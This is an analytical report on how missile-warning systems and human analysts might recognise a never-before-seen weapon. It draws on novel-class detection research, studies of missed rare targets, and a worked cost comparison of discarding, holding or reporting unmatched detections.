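These scores come from tests in which the researchers knew the number of classes. *AutoNovel* (2021) reports that every method it compared did best when this number was right. To estimate it, Vaze and colleagues tried different totals and chose the one that best recovered the labelled classes. They estimated 109 classes for an ImageNet set with 100, 231 for a set of 200 bird species, and 520 for a set of 683 plant species.

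The labels also determine what counts as a class. Vaze and colleagues note that people could label the same cars by manufacturer, model or variant, and each choice would give a different number of classes. Similarly, an analyst who classified launches by rocket might have grouped the Soviet FOBS with SS-9 missiles, while one who classified them by path might have grouped it with satellites. Neither grouping would have revealed that the FOBS was a new weapon.

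### Discovering classes one object at a time

A warning crew cannot wait for a large batch of examples. *PACO* (2026) defines on-the-fly category discovery as a task in which a system must decide on each input immediately, without future data or a second look. *TALON* (2026) describes a system that answers at once but updates its model only periodically.

Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, treat each decision as a comparison between the existing classes and a possible new one. The system calculates

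score for an existing class = number of members × fit to that class

score for a new class = α × fit to a typical class

and chooses the highest score. "Fit" is the probability density that a class's model gives the input, and α sets how readily the system creates classes. The researchers set α at one billionth, so an input that might join a class with 20 members must fit the "new" description 20 billion times better. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the network describes each image with 768 features. If the features were independent, an advantage of about 3 percent on each would be enough. Changing α by a factor of a million altered overall accuracy by only about three points at most in three collections.

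The description of a typical class matters more, and it comes entirely from known classes. It is centered on the average of all the labelled examples and assumes that new classes vary much as the known ones do. This assumption is reasonable for birds, since an unfamiliar species still has a beak and feathers. The system correctly grouped 51.6 percent of images from new bird species, compared with 27.0 percent for an earlier method that also used no outside knowledge.

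For cars, the system created 177 classes, close to the actual 196, but it grouped only 19.7 percent of the images from new classes correctly. A plausible number of new weapon types could similarly mislead an analyst into trusting incorrect groupings.

The system also relied on later examples. When Gu and colleagues stopped it from updating its classes during the test, accuracy on new bird species fell from 51.6 to 27.0 percent. These scores cover the whole stream, so they do not measure how well the system handled the first example of each class.

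### When familiar things look different too

A new weapon may appear (semantic shift) just as the military changes its sensors (covariate shift). *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (Feng and Ge, 2025) tested this combination on a system that received labelled photographs of known classes, then unlabelled photographs and drawings of both known and new classes.

| Second type of image | New classes, photographs | New classes, second type | Known classes, second type |
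|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 61.2% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Sketches | 61.6% | 20.9% | 25.8% |
| Quick drawings | 55.1% | 9.0% | 7.8% |

With quick drawings, the system did about as badly on known classes as on new ones, so the change in style was the main problem. Adding unfamiliar images could also make the system worse at grouping photographs. An older method grouped 61.3 percent of the photographs correctly when the rest of the data were paintings, but only 47.4 percent when they were quick drawings.

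*ProtoGCD* (2025) reports that light corruption of the images, such as added noise, lowered accuracy more for new classes than for old ones, while heavy corruption affected both about equally.

Feng and Ge's method needs images of the second type during training, though not their labels. Engineers could collect these images for a new satellite by recording ordinary launches before relying on it, but not for conditions that first occur in an attack. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (Rathore et al., 2025) addresses this harder case by training on artificially altered images and withholding the real target data until use.

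### A weapon flown only once

Discovery methods assume that new classes differ from one another in the same ways as known classes, that each new class has several examples, and that researchers know or can estimate the number of classes. The first assumption may partly hold for a weapon flown once. The rocket that launches a glider has a plume like those of other rockets, but training on the differences between rockets may not help a system recognize a long, turning glide.

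The assumption that a new class has several examples fails for a weapon seen only once, and one discovery method would discard that weapon. Han and colleagues clean up their estimate of the number of new classes by rejecting, as outliers, any groups smaller than about 1 percent of the largest one. If the largest group were SpaceX's 165 orbital missions in 2025, a group of one would fall below the limit. The eleven Soviet tests that Hughes counted in August 1967 would have been kept unless the largest group had more than 1,100 members.

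A single flight can produce hundreds of measurements, which can establish what the object did, including whether it turned or left orbit. But together they provide only one example of any class, so they do not show how a second flight might differ or which features were peculiar to the first. Estimating the number of classes does not help either, since one odd flight could be a new weapon, an accident or a sensor fault.

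Open-set recognition does not need a second example of the weapon, so it is better suited to the weapon's first flight. The system that Gu and colleagues describe could also start a new class from one input, but until a second input arrived, that class would mean little more than "unknown."

### Tests on hypersonic vehicles and radar images

The most relevant open test is *Detection of the New Class of Hypersonic Targets* (2022), by researchers at Xidian University in China. The air around a hypersonic vehicle gets hot enough to glow, and the researchers tried to recognize a new vehicle from the spectrum of this light, using only simulated spectra. They treated RAM-C II, an American re-entry probe from the 1960s, as the known class and HTV-2, an experimental American glider, as the new one.

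The spectrum of the known vehicle, RAM-C II, changed so much with speed and altitude that the spectrum of the new vehicle, HTV-2, fell within its normal range. At an altitude of 50 km, RAM-C II's spectrum at Mach 25 was more like HTV-2's at Mach 25 than its own at Mach 20. A detector that compared HTV-2 with all the known spectra at once would have found nothing unusual.

The researchers therefore used clustering to divide the known spectra into six groups, one for each combination of speed and altitude. They then compared the new spectrum with each group, using an isolation forest to measure how unusual it was. If it was unusual in every group, they classified the vehicle as new. They report 100 percent accuracy over 100 repetitions.

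That score is weak evidence about real weapons. The simulation included only two vehicles, and the researchers chose a key setting of the detection rule using the same data. The paper describes the airflow underlying the spectra as numerically calculated in one place and as measured in another. Most importantly, a known vehicle at an unrecorded speed could look unusual in every group, just as a new vehicle would. A convincing test would include such flights and count how often the method wrongly labelled them new.

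The study's finding about grouping is more useful than its score. Known objects can vary so widely that they hide a new one, and comparing it only with similar objects can reveal it. To group objects this way, a warning system would need an independent estimate of speed and altitude, or enough past flights to form reliable groups.

Public radar data for such tests are also limited. A review of 3D applications by Li and colleagues lists SAMPLE, a collection of real and synthetic radar images of ground vehicles, not missiles in flight. A detector tested on such a mixture might flag an image because a computer generated it, even if the vehicle was familiar. Researchers can check for this by including synthetic images of known vehicles and counting how many the detector flags.

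### What "unknown" tells a commander

An "unknown" label means the system could not match a detection to a known class. The cause may be a new weapon, a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions, or two familiar objects in one view. OpenMax rejected a photograph of a lizard and a jeep, but recognized each one when Bendale and Boult cropped the image around it.

The label can change the probability of an attack without settling whether there is one. Suppose a system labels 80 percent of new weapons and 5 percent of harmless objects "unknown," and one detection in a million is a new weapon. An object labelled "unknown" then has a 16 in a million chance of being a new weapon. If the system assigns a known class instead, the chance falls to about one in five million. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the first for weapons that have never flown.

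Whether an object is hostile is a separate question from what class it belongs to. The three objects that American fighters shot down in February 2023 were unidentified and probably harmless. The re-entry vehicle launched from Vandenberg in October 2026 was a familiar type of weapon on a test flight, and the drones that attacked Russian bombers in 2025 were also a familiar type. A commander who receives an "unknown" label still needs to find out where the object came from, where it is going and what it could reach.

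## Whether human analysts recognize novelty better than automated detectors

The usual argument for giving unfamiliar detections to people is that people bring context and can form new explanations, while a detector only compares its input with past data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue similarly in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that older, rule-based software often performs poorly in new situations because it can follow only the rules its designers gave it, whereas people can react to an event in its wider context.

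Recognizing novelty involves noticing that something is odd, explaining it and deciding what to do. An analyst or detector that does one of these well may not do the others well. Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, airport security and astronomy.

### A gorilla in the lung scans

In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. The study also included 25 people without medical training, who all missed it.

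Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers, including Drew's. In the largest study, 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees mentioned a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. Some others may have seen it and said nothing, because the researchers only asked for comments at the end of an online survey.

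Radiologists can miss medically important abnormalities when they are looking for something else. In one study, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Of these, 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes.

Evidence that experience helps people notice unexpected objects is mixed. Experience made little difference in the survey of 699, but in a simulated traffic stop, 33 percent of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 percent of trainees. Experience may help more when the unexpected object matters to the job. Hults and colleagues warn that many of the medical studies had small samples or did not explain how the researchers decided who had noticed the object.

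These results are weak evidence that software would do better, because a program trained only to find nodules would also miss the gorilla. People and detectors also share a bias toward detecting anomalies that resemble their targets. Observers tracking black shapes notice a dark gray intruder more often than a light gray one, and Anthony and colleagues found that detectors flagged ink marks more reliably when their color resembled a skin lesion's.

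The shared bias matters if a crew and a detector are supposed to back each other up. If each misses 30 percent of new weapons and their errors are independent, only 9 percent will be missed by both. If both look for rocket plumes and overlook the same cool gliders, as many as 30 percent could be missed by both.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

People also miss things they are looking for, especially when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session.

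| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work, so those seven were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the test session was an experiment. But they had more reason to be careful with what seemed to be real patients, so poor motivation probably doesn't explain the misses.

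*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The size of the effect is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

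A stricter threshold may not explain the whole increase in misses at the hospital. If evidence of cancer is normally distributed with equal spread in cases with and without cancer, a threshold strict enough to cut wrongly flagged cases from 27 to 20 percent would raise misses from 12 to about 17 percent, but they rose to 30 percent. The rest of the increase could be due to chance, since the change in wrongly flagged cases was not statistically significant, or to inattention.

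Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found evidence that inattention leads people to miss rare targets. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. The result relies on self-reports, but it suggests that software has an advantage because it applies the same threshold to every detection.

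Missile-warning crews may be especially prone to these errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when searchers learned after each display whether they had been right. Crews get similar feedback when they repeatedly learn that their alarms were harmless. Nuclear attacks are also far rarer than the targets in these experiments, most of which appeared in 2 to 5 percent of displays.

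Extremely rare targets may be even harder to find. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes results from a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage. Players found 92 percent of the banned items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players were not professionals, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, but all of the items were on the players' list of things to look for, and a new weapon would not be on an analyst's list.

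### Practice helps only with familiar targets

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of the many ways researchers have tried to help people find rare targets.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing searchers which parts of the display they have not looked at | No improvement |
| Making searchers wait before answering | The effect remained |
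| Showing half of the items at a time | No improvement |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people had to pick something even when no target was present |
| Asking next whether that item really is a target | The effect returned |
| Adding a period of frequent targets with feedback | Searchers found more rare targets |

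*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that showing people frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms in the original experiments. Becker and colleagues found no such increase when they repeated the method with 102 students. Another remedy is to let people correct themselves, as *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when allowed to.

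Becker and colleagues then tested whether practice with one target helps people find another. Participants searched for a rare T or a rare O, with 50 practice displays mixed in. The more often a letter appeared in practice, the better they became at finding it in the real displays. Those who practiced with only one letter became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had practiced with most, which may explain these results.

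Many countries use a similar method at airports, where software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Missile-warning crews could practice on simulated launches of known weapons, but this experiment suggests that doing so would not help them notice a new kind of weapon. Mixing simulated attacks into live data would also be dangerous. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays and was initially treated as a possible real attack.

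General advice to expect surprises may not be enough, because people can still miss an unexpected object if it differs from the surprises they have learned to expect.

### How astronomers explain odd signals

Astronomy provides the best examples of people explaining something new. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was reading paper charts from a new radio telescope when she noticed a small patch of "scruff" that looked like neither a star nor ordinary interference. Her team had decided not to automate this work at first, partly because a person could recognize kinds of signal that would be hard to program a computer to identify. A faster recorder showed regular pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. The team considered whether they came from human interference or another civilization. Bell found a second source before the team published in February 1968. Astronomers soon concluded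 that the pulses came from spinning neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars.

Volunteers have made discoveries too. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project when she asked about a strange blue patch near one of them. Astronomers judged it to be new and eventually explained it as gas lit up by a galaxy whose bright center had since faded. Other volunteers recognized a class of small, round, green galaxies, which they called "peas," and collected pictures of them. Astronomers used these examples to define the color of the class, and a computer search of about a million galaxies then found most of its members, roughly 250.

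Bell's pulses and van Arkel's blue patch are famous because someone asked about them. Nobody has a list of the oddities that people passed over, so these cases cannot show how often people overlook something new.

### An automated search of the Hubble archive

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched a much larger archive with software. They had 99.6 million small images of objects observed by the Hubble Space Telescope. Someone who looked at one image a second for eight hours a day would need more than nine years to see them all. Their system, AnomalyMatch, works as follows:

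1. The researchers label a few odd images and a set of ordinary ones. They started with only three odd images, all of disks of dust and gas around young stars, seen edge-on.
2. A neural network learns to separate the two groups. It also learns from unlabelled images by using its confident answers for slightly altered copies as labels for heavily altered copies.
3. The network ranks unlabelled images by how odd they look.
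4. The researchers label some of the highest-ranked images, then train the network again.

The network also gave high scores to odd objects that the researchers had not been looking for, including merging galaxies. They added these to the training set, which grew to 375 odd and 1,025 ordinary images. The final search took two to three days, and they then inspected the 5,000 highest-ranked images by eye.

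They reported 1,176 new anomalies in 19 classes, including 417 galaxy mergers and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas. The paper's summary gives 86 new candidate gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another, but its list of contributions gives 138.

O'Ryan and Gómez themselves judged which finds were new by checking whether an astronomical database linked any published work to an object at the same position. Most of the finds were new examples of known kinds, unlike Bell's discovery. The researchers classified objects with no published record by shape alone, so some classifications may change after further observations.

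The results also do not show how many odd objects the software missed, because the researchers inspected only about one image in 20,000 from the final ranking. Large galaxies often filled the frame and got low scores. The images were black and white, so a search like this could not have identified the green peas by their color.

Even so, this is strong evidence that software can help people notice more. Unlike a yes-or-no detector, ranking also lets the researchers inspect the oddest images without first deciding how odd an image must be to be flagged. But the software did not explain what it found, and people chose which kinds of oddity it should look for.

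### Explanations from general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can describe an image in words and suggest what caused it, so the distinction between people who explain and detectors that compare is now less clear. In 2025 Fiorenzo Stoppa and colleagues tested Google's Gemini on new spots of light in telescope images. The model classified each as a real event, such as an exploding star, or a fault in the image, and gave its reasons. With short instructions and 15 examples from each of three sky surveys, it was right about 93 percent of the time. Twelve astronomers rated its explanations as generally coherent.

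This is impressive for a model with no specific training for the task, and newer models are considerably stronger. But both possible answers were already on the list, and a coherent explanation can still be wrong. The test is therefore better evidence of how well a model interprets familiar kinds of anomaly than of how well it explains a new kind.

The September 2026 benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues is a harder test of noticing, but its images had already fooled human annotators, so it does not show that people would do better. It also did not require explanations.

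Past discoveries are poor tests for current models, because a model that correctly explained van Arkel's blue patch or the Soviet orbital flights of 1966 might have learned the answer from later accounts. A fairer test would use an object that scientists explained only after the model's training ended. Researchers would score whether the model's suggestions included the right explanation and how much confidence it placed in the wrong ones.

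### When people defer to the machine

A person who notices something the software has missed may still trust the software. Horowitz and colleagues call this automation bias and warn that, during a crisis, warning officers could defer to a computer instead of using their own judgment. They cite this danger as a reason to design automation carefully rather than reject it, and they think automation could also give leaders more time.

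In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

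An aid can also distract people without giving them any wrong information. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees guided a camera through a model of a patient's head. The 15 whose display outlined important structures steered more accurately than the 17 who used an ordinary display. But only one of the 15 noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17. In a later study, in which people watched a video of surgery, outlines made no difference to whether they noticed a stray swab, but a demanding counting task cut the share who noticed it from 47 to 8 percent. The extra work of using an aid may therefore be more harmful than the outlines themselves.

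In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and software working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the software and to hurt when the software was better. Nobody would know beforehand whether to trust people or software more with a new weapon.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women had a better result. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk ones while one read most of the rest. This method found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening, with 44 percent less reading and a similar rate of false positives. But the software had learned from many known cancers. A missile warning system trained in the same way on known weapons might give a new one a low score, and analysts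 would then give it less attention than before.

People may also help by comparing information from separate systems. Hayes suggests that "walkers" on American warning floors move between consoles, spot anomalies and connect discrepancies that digital systems and specialists at separate desks would miss. This is an inference, and the term may not refer to people at all, but such a job would be useful. At Pearl Harbor, nobody had both the radar report and the submarine report. Software could also combine such reports if its designers had connected the systems.

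### Minutes on a warning floor, months of analysis

Context does not always lead people to the right explanation. Petrov correctly doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, but Tyler wrongly assumed that the aircraft near Opana were American bombers. Both judged an ambiguous signal by what they expected. More time does not always help either. Israeli analysts had weeks to reconsider their "concept" in 1973 but did not abandon it.

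Extra time is most useful when people can collect new evidence. Bell's team used a faster recorder and searched for other sources, and the analysts who identified the Soviet orbital weapon could wait for more test flights. A warning crew can ask another crew to check, but it has only minutes and must rely mainly on data that its sensors are already collecting.

On a warning floor, people therefore lose much of their advantage in forming new explanations. Software can help most with noticing anomalies, because it can search data far faster than a crew can. AnomalyMatch's search, for example, averaged roughly 400 to 600 images a second. People can contribute more beforehand, by working out what a new weapon might look like and telling crews to watch for it.

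Medical evidence suggests that telling people what to look for can make a large difference to what they find. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two others, who had been told to look for that kind of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

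## What to do with a detection that fits no known pattern

After a person or a program notices an unfamiliar detection, a warning system can discard it, hold it for analysis or report it as a possible attack. The best choice depends on how likely the detection is to be a weapon and how much harm each mistake would do. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a small calculation with invented ones shows which of them matter.

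### Comparing the three actions

Suppose a system records 10 million detections, some of which match no pattern on its list. Each detection comes from noise, a harmless object, or a known or unknown weapon used in an attack.

| Cause | Detections | Share that match no pattern | Unmatched detections | Share of all unmatched detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8,000,000 | 5% | 400,000 | 80% |
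| Harmless object | About 2,000,000 | 5% | 100,000 | 20% |
| Known weapon | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.0004% |
| Unknown weapon | 10 | 80% | 8 | 0.0016% |

Unknown weapons are half as common as known ones in this example, but they produce four times as many unmatched detections because the system recognizes most known weapons. Even so, an unmatched detection has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a weapon of either kind.

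Let the cost of having an analyst examine one detection be 1. A missed weapon costs 200,000 and a false report of an attack costs 20,000. If the system holds a detection that turns out to be a weapon, the delay costs 80,000. If p is the probability of a weapon, and analysis always gives the right answer, then

expected cost of discarding = 200,000 × p

expected cost of holding = 1 + 80,000 × p

expected cost of reporting = 20,000 × (1 − p)

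The best action changes at fixed values of p, as in Chow's rule for abstention. Discarding has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1 in 120,000, reporting when p is above 20 percent, and holding in between. The table shows results for different values of p and of the loss from delay.

| Probability of a weapon | Cost of delay | Discard | Hold | Report | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
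| 0.0004% (known weapons only) | 80,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 20,000 | Discard |
| 0.002% (both kinds) | 80,000 | 4 | 2.6 | 20,000 | Hold |
| 0.002% | 190,000 | 4 | 4.8 | 20,000 | Discard |
| 10% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 8,001 | 18,000 | Hold |
| 10% | 190,000 | 20,000 | 19,001 | 18,000 | Report |
| 30% | 80,000 | 60,000 | 24,001 | 14,000 | Report |

In the first row, the designers have left unknown weapons out of the calculation, and discarding becomes the best action. When analysis would come too late to help, holding the detection loses most of its value, and the best alternative depends on the evidence. At 0.002 percent, the best alternative is to discard the detection, and at 10 percent it is to report it.

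An unmatched detection alone is far too weak to justify an attack report. To raise the probability of a weapon from 0.002 percent to 20 percent, a crew would need further evidence that is 12,500 times as likely if the source is a weapon as if it is harmless. Two independent observations could provide this if each were about 112 times as likely with a weapon as with a harmless source.

The reporting threshold also depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does. If a false report did as much harm as a missed attack, as it might in strategic warning, the threshold would rise from 20 to 71 percent. If the harm were only 200, which might be closer to that of a needless trip to a shelter, the threshold would fall to about 0.25 percent.

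The example leaves out test flights, which are often the first sign of a new weapon. They strengthen the case for holding an unexplained detection, because reporting a test as an attack would be a false alarm and discarding it would waste a chance to learn what the weapon looks like.

### A probability for something never seen

The weakest number in the example is the 10 unknown weapons in 10 million detections. No one can measure how often weapons of an unknown kind appear, so a critic could fairly call the number arbitrary and say the designers could choose it to get the answer they wanted.

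But designers who have a system discard every unmatched detection are also, in effect, setting the probability of an unknown weapon at zero, or at least too low to matter. With the costs above, discarding is best only if fewer than about 1 in 3.7 million detections come from unknown weapons. The designers therefore only need to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

This reply does not prove that the true figure is above that line, and someone could use the same argument to demand attention for any danger they can imagine. But the argument can justify only actions that take little effort. A guessed probability of one in a million may be reason enough for an analyst to look at a detection, but it is far below the 20 percent needed for a report.

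Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has failed to occur in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next one at 1 ÷ (n + 2), or about 0.1 percent after NORAD's 999 harmless conferences on possible threats. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every possible rate is equally likely. A common alternative assumption gives 0.05 percent, and both figures fall well inside the range for holding.

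By Laplace's rule, discarding a detection that fits no known pattern becomes the best action after about 120,000 such detections in a row have proved harmless. A sensor could produce that many quickly, so discarding may be reasonable for raw sensor readings but not for the much smaller number of events that software assembles from them.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed another method during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as

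number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

If a log of 20,000 events contains five kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is 1 in 4,000. If one new kind in 100 were a weapon, the chance that the next event is an unknown weapon would be 1 in 400,000, which is high enough to justify holding the detection. This calculation requires a record of events that fit no known pattern, so a system that deletes them also deletes the data needed to judge whether deleting them is safe.

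Both methods assume that the future will resemble the past. An enemy can choose when to use a new weapon, and may choose that weapon because warning systems do not recognize it. The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding how much data to store than for predicting an attack.

### A fast channel and a slow one

Because the thresholds for holding and reporting are so far apart, a single rule cannot serve both purposes well. A two-speed design would keep strict rules for attack reports, including dual phenomenology for strategic warning, and add a separate channel for whatever those rules reject. It could work as follows:

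1. Whenever a rule removes a detection, the software stores the original reading, the time, the sensor and the name of the rule.
2. The software counts rejections by sensor, region and rule, and alerts an analyst when a count jumps.
3. It groups similar rejections and ranks them by how unusual they are. Analysts review the top of the list and a random sample of the rest, since the ranking may miss some kinds of oddity.
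4. When analysts recognize a new kind of object, engineers add it to the fast channel's list and search the stored data for earlier examples.

The slow channel could not issue an attack report. An analyst who found something urgent could ask the warning crew to check it with another sensor, and the crew would then apply the usual rules. By contrast, when NORAD loosened its radar filters in 2023, the additional contacts went to crews who had to respond at once.

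Parts of this design already exist. For example, the military gives temporary catalogue numbers to unidentified objects in orbit, and AARO keeps an archive of unexplained sightings. But that archive doesn't include detections that a filter removed before anyone saw them.

### The ozone readings that NASA kept

The discovery of the ozone hole is a well-documented example of holding anomalies. In the popular story, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured the ozone loss over Antarctica, but software threw out the low values, and NASA found them only after British scientists announced the loss in May 1985. The Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* says that NASA's computer was programmed to ignore readings outside the expected range.

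Bhartia and McPeters, two members of the NASA team, correct this account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They explain that the software interpreted each reading using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick. The software could not reliably process a reading far outside that range, so it flagged the reading and left it out of the results, though the measurement stayed on file.

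Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cutoff at 180 units. NASA's *Annual Records* now lists minimums of 194 units in 1979 and 154 in October 1983.

Slow computers had put the team about nine months behind, so they did not process the October 1983 data until June 1984, or August by Gavin's account. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours. They first suspected the aging satellite but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite's values.

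The station was wrong because its staff had misread their instrument. The NASA team waited for the next spring's measurements, which confirmed the satellite's readings. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British paper appeared first.

Joseph Farman, the British paper's lead author, remembered NASA's part differently. A reader's comment below Gavin's article quotes an interview in which Farman said that nobody had been looking at the flagged data, though he granted that NASA "didn't delete it." Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, but the December 1984 summary supports them because it predates the British paper by five months.

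Because the team had kept the readings, they could recover them. They extended the standard profiles below 200 units and produced a map that later, better processing largely confirmed. They knew where to look because the number of flags had jumped. They did not need a good estimate beforehand of how likely such a loss was, and they lacked one, since scientists had expected total ozone to fall by only about 1 percent a decade.

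Requiring confirmation from a second source protects against false discoveries, but a faulty source can delay a true one, as the South Pole station did for months. Better communication might have helped. In October 1983 one of the British scientists wrote to a NASA center in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. Another center, in Maryland, ran the ozone instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the question.

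### When holding is not enough

NASA could wait for another Antarctic spring, but a weapon first used in war might arrive before an analyst opens the file. If the Soviet Union had attacked with its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) in 1965 without testing the complete system, a slow channel would have given no useful warning, though it might have collected traces of earlier component tests. In a long war, the stored data could help crews recognize a second attack.

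Analysts could also receive far more detections than they can examine. At five minutes each, the 500,000 unmatched detections in the example would take one person about 21 working years. Even if every detection is stored, most of the low-ranked ones will therefore go unread. An enemy who knew about the slow channel could add to the load by releasing large numbers of odd but harmless objects before an attack.

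Held detections create another danger in a crisis, because leaders who learn of an unexplained object may feel pressure to act on it even if analysts have labelled it only as unexplained. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that an AI system's opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker toward acting.

In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton argues that uncertainty about whether a weapon carries a nuclear or conventional warhead can last much longer before a launch than after it, which gives states time to take steps they could not take during a missile's flight. An anomaly that stays on file for days could have the same effect, especially if leaders already expect an attack.

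Analysts could reduce this pressure by telling leaders how many similar detections they are holding and how earlier ones turned out. But a history of harmless cases can reassure people too much, as earlier submarine contacts reassured Admiral Bloch at Pearl Harbor. Keeping the slow channel's contents from leaders would avoid both problems, but it might also keep them from learning of a detection that mattered.

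### What the Pentagon is asking for

American developers have put much of their effort into rejecting false detections. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes a proposal to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. Both methods could remove many false alarms, but either might also reject a new kind of weapon.

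In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, invited companies to propose a broader system. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for AI that combines satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence, because DIU says existing tools struggle to track emerging threats and "keep threat models current." The software should update its models of weapons' performance in real time and display results within five seconds, preferably two. Its alerts could go to analysts or feed automated workflows, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

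Several of the requirements would suit a two-speed design. The software must store several years of data, attach a confidence score to its outputs and record where the data came from. At DIU's normal rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, a year of data would take 11 to 16 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Raw sensor feeds would need much more space, but storing data at this stage costs little compared with analysts' time.

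In its call, DIU asks for software that assigns events to specific threat actors, platforms or patterns, which could encourage forced matches that a confidence score would not necessarily reveal. DIU does not ask companies to keep rejected detections or provide an "unknown" category. It does give credit to proposals whose software can use simulated data to evaluate future threats, which would help with weapons that someone has already imagined.

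### Chinese work on fusion and missed attacks

China's developing warning system combines large radars with infrared satellites, so it could check detections with two independent kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology). Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China probably does not require this check. They point to Chinese military research on fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into one verdict. Fusion can speed up detection and reduce the effect of an error in one sensor. But if commanders see only the combined verdict, they may not know whether two kinds of sensor detected the missile independently.

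Fusing data from different sensors could also hide an anomaly. If the infrared data resemble a satellite launch and the radar data match nothing, the disagreement may be the best clue that the object is new, but a combined score could obscure it. Separate verdicts for each kind of sensor would preserve the clue. Richter and Tom say they would be more inclined to think China uses dual phenomenology if there were evidence that it made such separate assessments.

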